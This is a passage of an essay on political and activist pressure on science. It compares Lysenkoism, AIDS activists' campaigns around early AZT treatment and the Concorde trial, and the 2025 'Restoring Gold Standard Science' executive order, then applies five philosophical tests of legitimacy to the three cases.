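In August 1989 American researchers stopped a trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. After about a year, 33 people in the placebo group had developed AIDS, compared with 11 in a group of similar size on a low dose. T-cell counts had risen too. In March 1990 the FDA extended its approval of AZT to everyone with HIV whose T-cell count was below 500, which made the drug's potential market more than ten times larger.

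The trial's investigators warned that the benefit might fade as the virus became resistant, and that AZT might delay AIDS without lengthening life. Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France were running a similar trial, Concorde. After seeing the American results, they decided that the long-term question was still open and continued the trial, but let participants switch to AZT if they wished.

Pressure may explain part of the difference. Martin Hirsch, one of the American researchers, later said they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld such a result. But he also thought the result required them to stop, and Ellenberg believed British doctors were generally more sceptical about treatments.

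Concorde followed 1,749 people for about three years. Half took AZT from the start, while the others took a placebo and in most cases began AZT only if they fell ill. The researchers announced their findings in 1993 and published them in full a year later. In both groups, 18 per cent had developed AIDS or died within three years. Survival was 92 per cent with early AZT and 94 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet T-cell counts had stayed higher in the group that started early. The American trial's findings about the first year were probably right, but T-cell counts had been a poor guide to later outcomes.

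Concorde was a setback for activists who had championed early treatment, including Delaney's group, and it sharpened a disagreement over how much evidence to demand. Harrington and others had left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group. In 1994 they urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, and proposed a very large trial to test whether it kept patients alive and well. Project Inform and other activists objected, and the FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995. From 1996, combinations that included drugs of this class dramatically reduced AIDS deaths. Harrington had good reason to distrust T-cell counts, but waiting for better evidence could also have led to more deaths.

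### The executive order of May 2025

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires federal agencies to make their science reproducible, transparent, clear about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, open to falsification, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind findings that influence important policies. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise relevant to the decision.

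Trump presented the order as a remedy for political interference under the previous president, Joe Biden. One of his examples is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's advice on reopening schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which incorporated edits from a teachers' union. In another, the fisheries service used a worst-case forecast for a species of whale even though it believed the forecast was very likely wrong, and a court overturned the service's opinion.

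Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a senior official from outside the career civil service, to handle alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline. Consulting officials with scientific expertise is optional. Unless another law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive means" of dealing with violations.

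A month later, the White House science office issued guidance (OSTP, 2025) telling agencies to encourage preregistration, pay for replications and support studies that rival teams design together. Agencies had to submit plans by 22 August 2025, with further reports due each September from 2026. University of Texas Libraries' *Gold Standard Science* links to many of the plans. NIH is the main funder of American medical research, and its *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) largely presents existing programmes as meeting the order's standards. The Department of Defense's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) also describes many of the principles as already part of the department's policies. If these plans are accurate, the order's main novelty is its enforcement procedure.

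Supporters see the order as overdue. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praises it for addressing findings that cannot be reproduced and for telling agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views. MeriTalk's *OSTP Unveils Agency Data AI Guidelines for Gold Standard Science* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wants to prevent anyone from misusing science for political ends.

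Opponents of the executive order mostly object to who judges the science. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, complains in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order does nothing to stop political interference before agencies release findings, and lets a political appointee decide when findings need correcting. The order also replaced Biden-era integrity policies that, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), aimed to reduce such interference. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, calls the order a smoke screen for a political agenda.

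Both sides could accept most of the nine standards, and many scientists were asking for preregistration and replication long before 2025. The objection to the enforcement procedure is stronger, because an appointee who dislikes a finding can nearly always point to some real uncertainty in it. A comment hosted by the National Academies on the guidance asks agencies to apply the standards equally to scientific claims and to criticisms of them. An appointee who corrected exaggerated warnings but left exaggerated reassurances alone would be applying the standards unequally. The order itself restricts overly precautionary assumptions, but it restricts overly reassuring ones only when they are highly unlikely.

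Outside the order, the administration has also taken or proposed steps that affect which research gets done. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit in its administrator's office, and an official there has said that the administration's priorities sway its research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Krieger (2026), in *Three Looming Executive Branch Threats to Science for the Public Good*, warns that a rule proposed in May 2026 would let political appointees control federal grants and cancel them at will. In July a White House report called for alternatives to traditional peer review, according to *White House Unveils Science Funding Overhaul with AI Focus* (2026). Such alternatives might help ideas that established scientists dislike, but they could also reduce the number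 of experts whom appointees would have to overrule.

### Five tests applied to three episodes

| Position and its question | Lysenko | AIDS activists | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation: did anyone treat pressure as evidence? | Yes, when party approval settled the matter | Rarely; they argued about access and trial design | Not in its text; depends on the appointees' rulings |
| Social causes: what made people believe? | Explains both sides, condemns neither | The same | The same |
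| Criticism: could opponents object and get an answer? | Only at great risk, and hardly at all in the first years after the 1948 session | Yes | Promised, but an appointee has the last word |
| Costs of error: was the harm of mistakes at issue? | Partly, but heredity is a question of fact | Yes | Yes, with more attention to false alarms than to missed dangers |
| Pursuit: did pressure open or close lines of research? | Closed genetics | Opened neglected ones | Favours replication; other measures may close some |

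The social-causes view has no test of legitimacy, so it gives no grounds for condemning even Lysenko, but it does help explain the dispute over early AZT treatment. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarises his view that people accept a trial as definitive only if they trust those who run or interpret it. Two groups of experts drew different conclusions from the same American figures, so the figures alone cannot explain the difference. The Concorde trial fits this account less well, since its results disappointed people on both sides of the Atlantic who had trusted AZT.

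The other four positions all condemn what happened in 1948, but they differ over the earlier decisions. Delay is deadly in a famine, so someone who sets the standard of proof by how much harm an error would do could defend trying vernalization on weak evidence. That argument supports planting some fields and measuring the harvest, but not risking a starving country's seed everywhere at once. A famine also does not make it more likely that chilling a seed changes its heredity.

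The two views also differ over the FDA's 1990 decision. A defender of the separation view would have wanted the agency to report a benefit lasting about a year, say that the long-term effect was unknown, and leave the choice to patients. Someone concerned with inductive risk could accept the wider approval if patients feared untreated infection more than a useless and toxic drug. That argument depends on which patients are consulted. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, 80 per cent were men and 78 per cent were white. The members had campaigned for other people to be admitted to trials, but they could not report from experience how those people weighed the risks.

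The positions differ most on the 2025 order. Philosophers who want scientists to defer to elected officials on how bad different errors would be have reason to welcome a president's instructions about precaution, provided that officials don't present those instructions as findings of fact. Longino's conditions count against letting one appointee have the final say on a scientific dispute, even if that appointee is usually right.

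When people put pressure on science, it is more revealing to ask whether results could go against them than whether they gave reasons, because Lysenko gave reasons too. Failed harvests in 1935 did him no harm, whereas the FDA could have rejected the pentamidine data, and after the Concorde trial some of the best-known activists demanded stronger evidence. By the same test, the order will look more like a scientific standard if appointees sometimes correct claims that the administration likes, and like pressure if they never do.

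This rule fits the cases suspiciously well because we already know how they ended. Writers choose Lysenko because he was wrong, as *Anti-science kills* does to draw lessons for current American disputes. Someone in 1988 who knew only that angry outsiders were accusing experts of causing deaths and demanding faster results for dying people could not have told whether those outsiders resembled Lysenko. In the 1970s, American cancer patients had campaigned on similar grounds for laetrile, an extract of apricot stones, which did not work when researchers finally tested it.

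There are only three episodes, and they differ in several ways, so many rules would fit them equally well. A fairer test would list cases before anyone knew how they turned out. For example, researchers could take every drug the FDA has approved on a surrogate marker, record how hard patients campaigned for it, and then see whether later trials confirmed its benefit.
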